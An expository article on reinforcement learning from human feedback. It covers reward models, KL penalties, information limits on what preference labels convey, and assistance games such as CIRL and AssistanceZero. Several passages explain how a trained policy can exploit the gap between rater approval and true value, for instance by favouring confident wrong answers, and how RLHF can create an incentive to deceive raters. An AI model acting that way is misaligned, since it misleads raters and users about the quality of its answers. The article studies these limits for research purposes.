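# Limits of learning from human preference feedback when the human is the only source of information about the goal

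## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is, and most people can recognise a decent summary far more easily than they can specify one in code. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn what someone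 wants from what they choose.

If people's choices are the training process's only information about what they want, the process cannot learn any preferences that those choices don't reveal. How serious this limit is depends on the details of the method.

### The training pipeline

Training on human preferences starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model can produce both good and bad answers, and learning to predict text does not particularly train it to favour the good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but it should not present it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

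The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who compare or score outputs for training.

1. Raters wrote examples of good answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts, and this gave the starting model.
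2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each recorded comparison is one label.
3. The team fitted a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters, to predict which output a rater would prefer.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

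The last step used the reward model's scores instead of human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from models that had only been through step 1.

These small datasets had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fit the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

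### From labels to a reward model

A label records only which output won. The reward model has to turn many such records into a score for each output, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two outputs have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. When the rewards differ by 1, the rater has about a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 raises that to about 95%. Labels therefore agree more often as the gap grows, which lets a learner estimate the size of the gap from labels that record only which output the rater picked.

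Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one label is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for a label preferring A and 1.31 for a label preferring B. Over many labels, the average loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match the raters' actual percentages. The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to the score of every output for a given prompt doesn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues show that this shift doesn't change the best policy either.

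The fitted reward gap between outputs A and B is 1 whenever raters pick A 73% of the time, whatever their reasons. The reward model predicts approval (how good an output looks to the rater) and has no access to true value (how good the output is by the goal of the training). Casper and colleagues note that a model can exploit any difference between the two. In the InstructGPT project, some of the difference was deliberate. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what it really cared about.

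### Optimising the policy

The language model in training is the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximized expected reward, the best policy would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, measuring the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

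The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q, written KL(P ‖ Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Roughly, it measures how much evidence against Q each draw from P provides. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and an observer thinks it is fair, each toss gives the observer an average of 0.53 bits of evidence against fairness. If the coin is fair, the figure is zero. The order of the two distributions matters. If an observer is certain that a fair coin always lands heads, the divergence is infinite, because a single tail rules that belief out.

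With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an output, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where τ sets the price of moving (many papers write β). The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

The trained policy is the starting policy with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

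Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and the reward gap between them is 1. With τ = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, the same rate at which raters choose it. With τ = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. If the starting model gives an output zero probability, the trained policy does too, however high the reward. In practice, training only approximates this solution.

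Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the penalty preserves variety in the outputs and keeps them close to the text the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy's predicted reward rises but the quality of its outputs does not.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, which removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. It fits the policy directly to the same preference labels under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it uses no information about the goal that the older pipeline lacked.

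### Measuring what labels carry

Korbak and colleagues interpret the reweighting formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This raises the question of how much evidence there is, which information theory can make precise. Let θ be the goal, an unknown parameter that determines the true value of every output.

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If a learner's only information about the goal θ is that it is equally likely to be "prefer brief answers" or "prefer thorough answers", then θ has an entropy of 1 bit.

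The mutual information between θ and the label L is the average amount by which learning L reduces uncertainty about θ: I(θ; L) = H(θ) − H(θ | L). If the learner asks a rater "brief or thorough?" and the rater answers correctly 90% of the time, the answer reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. A rater who answers by tossing a fair coin provides none.

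Under the data processing inequality, nobody can add information about a source by processing a report of it. A friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result with 90% accuracy, which conveys 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A second friend passes the report on, also with 90% accuracy. The final message matches the toss 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Even a second friend who made no errors could only have preserved the original 0.53 bits.

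RLHF has the same structure. The goal θ influences the labels, the labels determine what the reward model learns, and the reward model shapes the policy. If nothing else in training depends on θ, the mutual information between the goal and the trained policy cannot exceed the mutual information between the goal and the labels. A larger reward model or a better optimiser may preserve more of the information in the labels, but neither can add to it. The assumption that nothing else depends on θ is a strong one, because a pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of writing about what people want, and some of that writing may contain information about θ.

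### Random error and systematic error

The effect of raters' mistakes depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In the usual formal model, as Casper and colleagues set it out, a piece of feedback is a function of the rater, the example and a random noise term. The noise covers slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button. If slips are independent of one another and raters still favour the better output more often than not, collecting more labels makes the ranking reliable. Suppose A is better than B and raters pick it 73% of the time. The standard error of the observed share is about 4 percentage points after 100 labels and under half a point after 10,000. The ranking is then no longer in doubt, even though each label is as unreliable as before.

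Suppose that A is correct and cautiously worded while B is wrong and confident, and that raters unwittingly give confidence a bonus worth 1.5 on the reward scale. A is truly better by 1, but B now leads by 0.5 in approval, so raters pick A only 38% of the time. Ten thousand labels will establish that 38% to within about half a percentage point, which strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. Averaging doesn't remove such errors because they are systematic, meaning they lean the same way each time. Casper and colleagues observe that mistakes can correlate across raters, for example when asking raters to choose text that satisfies certain constraints leads them to favour evasive or insubstantial answers.

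Systematic error does not always destroy information. A rater who always picks the worse output is as useful as a perfect one, provided the learner has this information and reverses the labels. But if the learner assigns equal probability to the rater being always right and always wrong, and has no other evidence about the rater or the goal, even a thousand labels from that rater will not change the probabilities it assigns to two opposite goals. What the learner can infer therefore depends heavily on the rater model, its assumption about how labels depend on the goal. Standard RLHF uses a very simple rater model, which assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and treats their approval as true value.

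Agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether their errors are random or shared. Random errors and honest differences of opinion lower agreement, while a shared bias raises it. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. The models' predictions therefore generalized well to new raters recruited in much the same way, which is encouraging about random error but provides little evidence about biases the whole group shared.

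Both kinds of error are distinct from initial uncertainty about the goal, which is the entropy in θ before any label arrives. Even flawless labels would reduce that uncertainty only gradually. The central question is what the policy cannot learn, however many labels it receives, if labels are the only evidence about the goal. Much of the theory treats this problem as an assistance game, a cooperative game in which human and machine share one payoff and only the human knows what it depends on.

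### Preference labels among other signals in 2026

The leading laboratories combine human preference labels with other training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic also trained on text generated by other models, and aimed the later stages of training at the values in a written constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data as post-training material, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Google Cloud customers can also tune Gemini models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, which *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other ways.

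OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training mainly as reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, and the company credits that reasoning with helping its models follow written policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists training data from user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and examples of real-world knowledge work that experienced professionals helped to create. The summary has no separate entry for preference comparisons, though they could fall under several of its broader headings.

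Some evidence also suggests that the later stages of training matter less than one might expect. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released models. The two sets scored very similarly on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe responses, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this, and warns against extending the result to other model families or future Gemini models. If it holds more widely, the examples used in fine-tuning deserve as much scrutiny as the labels. Those examples also depend on human judgement, because a person, or a model that learned from people's judgements, had to decide that they were good. A rater's limits matter most on tasks where no test, written rule or trusted example settles which answer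 is better.

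## Preference training as a game between a learner and its raters

When no test or written rule settles which answer is better, the rater has information that the training process needs, and how much of it the learner receives depends on both the rater and the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this situation as a game between a human and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

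The paper was a response to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws in using IRL to align a machine with a person. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the person's reward as its own and try to get coffee for itself. A designer can fix this by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as IRL assumes, isn't teaching the robot. A teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and answer its questions about the buttons, which takes longer than just making the coffee.

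### The assistance game

The 2016 definition has these parts:

- a set of world states, S
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the machine, A^R
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which give the chance of each next state after both players act
- a set of possible goals, Θ, one of which is the true goal θ for the whole game
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive
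- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a goal drawn from the prior. Both players see the state, but only the human sees the goal. At each step, the players observe the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ).

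In an assistance game, the machine earns rewards but doesn't observe them. Its strategy can depend only on past states and actions, so it can't learn the goal θ by trial and error. If the starting state is independent of θ, the human's actions are the machine's only evidence about θ beyond the prior. This makes the game a natural model of training in which raters are the only source of information about the goal, although it makes the strong assumption that the human knows θ from the start.

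The human has an incentive to teach and the machine has an incentive to learn because they share a payoff, and the human does better when the machine estimates θ more accurately. The definition does not separately require either behavior. Earlier models of assistance treated the human as part of the environment, so they could not represent the human's incentive to teach.

### Finding the best pair of strategies

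Games in which cooperating players see different things are very hard to solve in general. Each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen, and the known general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows that the other does not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule, such as "press the left button if you want brief answers and the right one if you want thorough answers". The human applies the rule to the true goal. The coordinator then sees which button the human pressed and updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

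new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × P(a^H | θ).

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in a world it can't fully see. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ) of current state and goal. So some optimal pair of strategies depends on the history only through the current state and the machine's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible goals.

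The reduced problem can still be large, because the coordinator has to choose among rules at every step, and with 3 human actions and 10 possible goals there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this computation by taking advantage of the human's full information. Using a coordinator also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program people this way, so the optimal pair of strategies is better read as an upper limit on what the players could achieve.

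### Why an expert is not always the best teacher

In the paper's main example, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The machine initially treats all values of θ as equally likely.

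An expert who thinks only about the first move makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. The expert chooses one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this behaviour and sees two staples infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49. The expert's two staples are worth 1.02 and the machine's 90 staples are worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each item instead, those are worth 1.00. The machine then infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth another 50, for a total of 51.00. The human's first move is worth 0.02 less than the expert's, but the total is about 4 higher.

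For θ below one half, making one of each is better when 1 + 50 exceeds 92(1 − θ), so when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper end of the range is 51/92, or about 0.554. The machine's replies are still the best response to this behavior, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The expert's action carries 1 bit of information about θ, because it is almost always one of two equally likely choices. The teacher's action carries about 1.39 bits. With the teacher, the pair's expected total rises only from 69.00 to 69.27, and even a machine that knew θ exactly would bring it only to 69.28. The example still shows that a person who acts perfectly by their own goal can reveal less about it than one who allows for how the machine will interpret the action.

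Preference labels can mislead a learner when raters are too consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner estimates the reward gap between two answers from how often raters disagree. If raters always pick the slightly better answer, the learner infers an enormous gap. If they picked it only 52% of the time, the learner would infer that the two answers were nearly equal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared a teaching strategy with expert demonstration in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human moved through a grid, and a machine used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the reward of each location from the path. The expert went straight to the location with the highest reward and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching strategy also visited the other high-reward area. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, with either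 3 or 10 features to learn, the teaching strategy did better than the expert on every measure. The machine did best when it modelled the human as moderately noisy. It learned nothing when it modelled the human's behaviour as random, and when it modelled the behaviour as perfect, many different goals predicted the same path.

### From the game to preference training

Five restrictions turn the general game into preference training.

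1. The human only communicates. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) calls a game "communicative" when the human's choice of action doesn't affect how the world changes. A rater's label has this property, since it doesn't answer the user's question or edit the output.
2. The only available messages are comparisons. The machine shows two outputs for a prompt, and the human's action is to pick one of them.
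3. Learning comes before acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this version apprenticeship: the human has moves during a learning phase, and then the machine acts alone in a deployment phase.
4. The machine assumes a fixed strategy for the rater. In standard preference training this is the Bradley-Terry model, with true value as the hidden score. The machine's best response is to update its belief about θ after each label.
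5. The machine acts on the belief it has at the end of the learning phase. Because no more evidence can arrive, its best strategy is to maximise the average reward over the goals it still considers possible.

This leaves reward learning, in which one part of a system estimates what people want and another part acts to optimise for that estimate. Rohin Shah and colleagues set out the equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that the estimate can be a probability distribution over reward functions, which the acting part uses to maximise expected reward.

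The third restriction rules out some useful plans. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies use the same crust. In an assistance game, it can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that must settle the reward before it acts can't plan this way, because it can't ask questions once it starts acting. An assistance player also has reason to ask only about things that affect what it will do, whereas a separate reward learner may ask about preferences that never matter.

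*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a game in which the machine first acts for a while with no way to learn about the reward, and the human then communicates the whole reward function. The best strategy in the early period trades off expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. A machine that had already settled on one goal would have no reason to preserve its ability to pursue others.

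### Where practice departs from the game

Real preference training rewards the policy differently from even the restricted game. In an assistance game, the machine's reward is the true value of its action, whether or not the human notices how good the action was. In RLHF, the policy's reward is predicted approval minus the KL penalty. Suppose an answer has a true value of 0 but looks as though it is worth 1. An assistance player gets 0 for giving that answer, while an RLHF policy gets 1 before the KL penalty.

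*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) argues that assistance games remove an incentive for deception that RLHF creates. The argument is sound for the two objectives, but it is harder to apply in training. If people's judgements are the only available measure of true value, the developer has nothing else on which to base the machine's reward. The developer can write down a rater model that accounts for deception and train the machine to do well by the goals this model infers, but the protection against deception then depends on how good the rater model is.

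Practice also departs from the game in how it handles uncertainty. The usual reward model is a single fitted function, and the policy has no explicit belief about θ. Averaging over goals at the end loses nothing in a strict two-phase game, but it can once a deployed model can talk to its user. Suppose a model should assign 60% probability to the user wanting a brief answer and 40% to the user wanting a thorough one, and that a matching answer is worth 1 and any other answer 0. A brief answer is then worth 0.6 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9, if we subtract 0.1 for the user's time. But if the model were trained as though every user wanted brief answers, a brief answer would score 1 and asking first would still score 0.9, so training would favor answering without asking.

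Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that training language models to produce highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. The usual setup tends to have this effect, but it could be changed. Shah distinguishes how people train a system from how the trained system behaves, and notes that human feedback could train a model that acts like an assistance player. Raters could, for example, compare whole conversations and favour those in which the model asked a useful question.

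In standard RLHF, the rater is also no longer a player. The labels are data collected beforehand, and the learner is designed as if raters report their preferences without considering what it will infer from them. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that the industry adopted a much cruder method than the one these papers proposed, with "no jointly acting human alongside the AI". Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and also not very fruitful as theory.

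### Games between policies

Some newer training methods also use game theory, but the rater is not a player. In Nash learning from human feedback, the players are two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer to the other's, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can raise its payoff by changing alone. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy.

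The game formulation is useful when preferences go in circles. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. The game still has a solution, which is to give each answer a third of the time. In practice, a network trained on raters' labels usually replaces the rater, and developers often add a KL penalty.

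In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. In one version for human feedback, both players are policies. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to write one that raters will prefer. In another version, the players are a policy and a reward model, and one is trained to account for how the other will react. Researchers use this second version to study repeated rounds of training, where a reward model fitted to old outputs can give the policy misleading rewards once the policy has changed.

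| Setting | Players | Moves | Who knows the goal θ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Human and machine | Any actions in a shared world | The human; the machine has a prior and watches the human act | True value, shared |
| Two-phase assistance with comparisons | Rater and machine | The rater labels pairs, then the machine acts alone | The rater; the machine updates a belief from labels | True value, shared |
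| RLHF in practice | The policy alone | The policy produces outputs after raters have labelled | Developers treat raters as knowing it; the policy has no explicit belief | Predicted approval, minus a KL penalty |
| Nash learning | Two policies | Both answer the same prompt | Neither player | Chance of winning the comparison |
| Stackelberg learning | Two policies, or a policy and a reward model | A leader commits and a follower responds | Neither player | Based on raters' preferences |

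In the Nash and Stackelberg methods, the rater supplies the payoffs and θ doesn't appear. In the earlier example, raters pick a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one 62% of the time. If those are the only two answers and there is no penalty, the Nash equilibrium is to give the confident wrong answer every time. These methods make better use of preferences that a single score can't represent, but they learn from the same labels.

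### How the rater's strategy sets the information

A small game shows how much the outcome depends on the rater's strategy. The goal is again equally likely to be "brief" or "thorough". The rater sees the goal, compares a short answer with a long one and sends one label. The machine sees the label and gives one of the two answers. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the answer matches the goal and 0 otherwise.

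The rater has four fixed strategies, and so does the machine. Their average payoffs are:

| Rater's strategy | Machine follows the label | Machine reverses the label | Machine always answers short | Machine always answers long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer that fits the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks the answer that doesn't fit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
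| Always picks long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top two rows, the label depends on the goal and carries the full 1 bit of information about it. In the bottom two rows, the label is the same under either goal, so it carries no information. No machine strategy can raise the payoff above 0.5 in those rows, however many more labels the same rater provides.

A shared payoff doesn't guarantee that the players will end up in the top rows. If the machine always gives the short answer, the rater gains nothing by labelling informatively, and if the rater always picks long, the machine gains nothing by reading the labels. Each is doing as well as possible given what the other does, so this useless arrangement is also an equilibrium. The players need a convention about what a label means, and standard preference training imposes one by assuming that raters favour outputs with higher true value.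 This confines the machine to the "follows the label" column, which works perfectly with the rater in the top row but fails completely with the rater in the row below.

Raters can fall between these cases. Suppose a rater always picks the long answer when the goal is "thorough" but tosses a coin when the goal is "brief". One label carries 0.31 bits about the goal, and the learner can earn at most 0.75 on average. Repeated labels help, because ten "long" labels in a row are 1,024 times as likely under "thorough" as under "brief". But the learner has to know the rater's strategy to benefit fully. A Bradley-Terry learner would treat the coin tosses as evidence that short and long answers are equally good, and would become more confident of this with more tosses.

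### When the human is still learning

The assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the beginning. In *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017), neither player knows the reward function, and only the human observes the rewards as they arrive. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) works out a simpler version in detail.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, the learner decides which arm to pull, and the human sees what it pays. The learner sees the suggestions and its own pulls, but not the payouts. The aim is to minimise regret, the shortfall in payout compared with always pulling the best arm.

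If the human already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the machine can simply pull the arm suggested most often so far. Its total expected regret then stays bounded however long the game lasts, whereas an ordinary bandit player's regret must grow at least logarithmically with time.

The same strategy can fail badly with a human who is still learning. Suppose the human suggests whichever arm has the highest average reward so far. A few unlucky pulls can make a good arm look bad. The human then stops suggesting it, so the machine stops pulling it, and neither gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this has a nonzero probability of happening, and that it causes a loss in every later round. A better machine would sometimes pull neglected arms so that the human could learn their rewards. If the human suggests the arm with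 the highest average reward more often than any other, some strategy of this kind ensures that the pair eventually pulls the best arm almost all the time.

A human who plays worse alone can be easier to help. A human using the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy suggests the last arm again if it gave a reward and switches at random if it didn't. Alone, this player never settles on the best arm. But when each pull yields either 1 or 0, the machine can infer the previous reward exactly from each suggestion. It therefore has the same information as an ordinary bandit player and can do just as well. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted win-stay, lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

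Chan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the human has to communicate. If there are N arms, each equally likely to be best, and the machine pulls a wrong arm with probability at most f, then the human's suggestions must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and a 10% error rate, that is 8 bits. In the simulations, strategies whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm had lower regret when assisted, with a correlation of −0.82 across 12 strategies.

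When the machine wrongly assumed that the human already knew the best arm, assistance was worse than no assistance for every learning strategy except one. For a human who usually chose the arm with the best record and occasionally chose at random, assistance raised total reward by 2.13 over 50 rounds when the machine had the right model of the human, and lowered it by 3.95 when it had the wrong one. The simulated humans were simple algorithms, so the results are only weak evidence about real people. But something similar could happen with raters who form their view of what makes a good summary while they are labelling summaries. A learner that gives their first and last labels equal weight treats their preferences as fixed when they are still developing.

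### Guarantees over many rounds

The bandit results concern what a machine can do with a given human strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether both players can learn good strategies together in reasonable computing time. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

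The natural benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, and finding it is a large search. With 10 goals and 5 actions for each player there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. The paper defines α-assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players actually earned).

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret per round shrinks to zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This means that in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction for all such games unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

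The number 1 − 1/e is a well-known limit on how closely efficient algorithms can maximise submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. The value of an assistant's strategy is such a function. The strategy amounts to a menu that lists one response for each human action, and the human picks the best item for the current goal. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has good ones.

The players also have to coordinate. In the proposed method, the human changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the assistant has time to adjust to each strategy before it changes. Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average regret per round by a factor of 10 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a change of strategy, total regret grows roughly as √T, and the same reduction takes about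 100 times as many rounds.

These guarantees don't directly apply to training on labels alone. The assistant in this model sees the reward after each round, which gives it evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the human's action. The human also has to run a demanding algorithm.

The benchmark also depends on how much the human can express. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, each with its own correct response, and the human can send only one of two signals per round. The best possible human-learner pair responds correctly to two of the ten goals. A guarantee of 63% of that is about 13% of the maximum reward, and better algorithms could raise it to at most 20%.

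### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. The human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most of the actions are unavailable at any given moment.

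If all of those goals were equally likely, identifying one would take more than 1,300 bits. Houses are much more regular than that, so an assistant can help before it has worked out the whole plan. It needs little information about the goal to dig out a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

The team first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The assistant could easily build a house when it had the plan, but without one it learned to do almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. The reward also depended on the human's moves, which made the training signal very noisy. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned board games using a neural network and a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and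 the search uses those predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain.

The team tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human, which had learned to imitate people.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Proximal policy optimisation, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
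| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated it as much more helpful than an assistant trained by pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It could learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

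These results weaken the case that assistance games are too hard to use outside toy problems, and Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the approach might replace RLHF for language models. Two features of the Minecraft game would be hard to reproduce with language models. First, the simulator chooses the goal during training, so it can reward the assistant according to that goal. Second, the team's model of how people build houses was good enough to infer a plan from a few blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a set of tests might stand in for the goal of a coding task. But a rater comparing two essays has no finished plan to judge them against, and the developer has no simulator that could supply one.

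## Where information about the goal can come from

Without a simulator to supply the goal, a training process has to learn it from data. In practice, raters' labels are not the only such data, although assuming they are makes the theory much simpler. Pretraining text, written principles, the state of the world and automatic tests can all carry information about what people want. It is less clear whether any of that information comes from a source other than people.

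### How much a policy can learn from labels

The data processing inequality limits how much a policy can learn about the goal θ:

I(θ; policy) ≤ I(θ; training data).

If the data consist of n yes/no labels, the right-hand side is at most n bits, because n labels can form only 2ⁿ patterns. Ten labels can lead a given training procedure to at most 1,024 different policies. If a million goals are equally likely and each needs its own policy, training on ten labels will produce the right policy at most about 0.1% of the time. Most real labels carry much less than one bit. Choosing good comparisons can bring a learner closer to the n-bit limit but can't raise it, provided the choice depends on θ only through earlier labels.

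The limit is small compared with the size of a language model. In the InstructGPT project, a ranking of nine outputs gave 36 labels but carried at most 18.5 bits, because there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine outputs without ties. Even if raters had ranked nine outputs for all 33,000 or so prompts, they would have provided at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The smallest InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, which take up 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The rankings can therefore account for very little of what that model learned in training.

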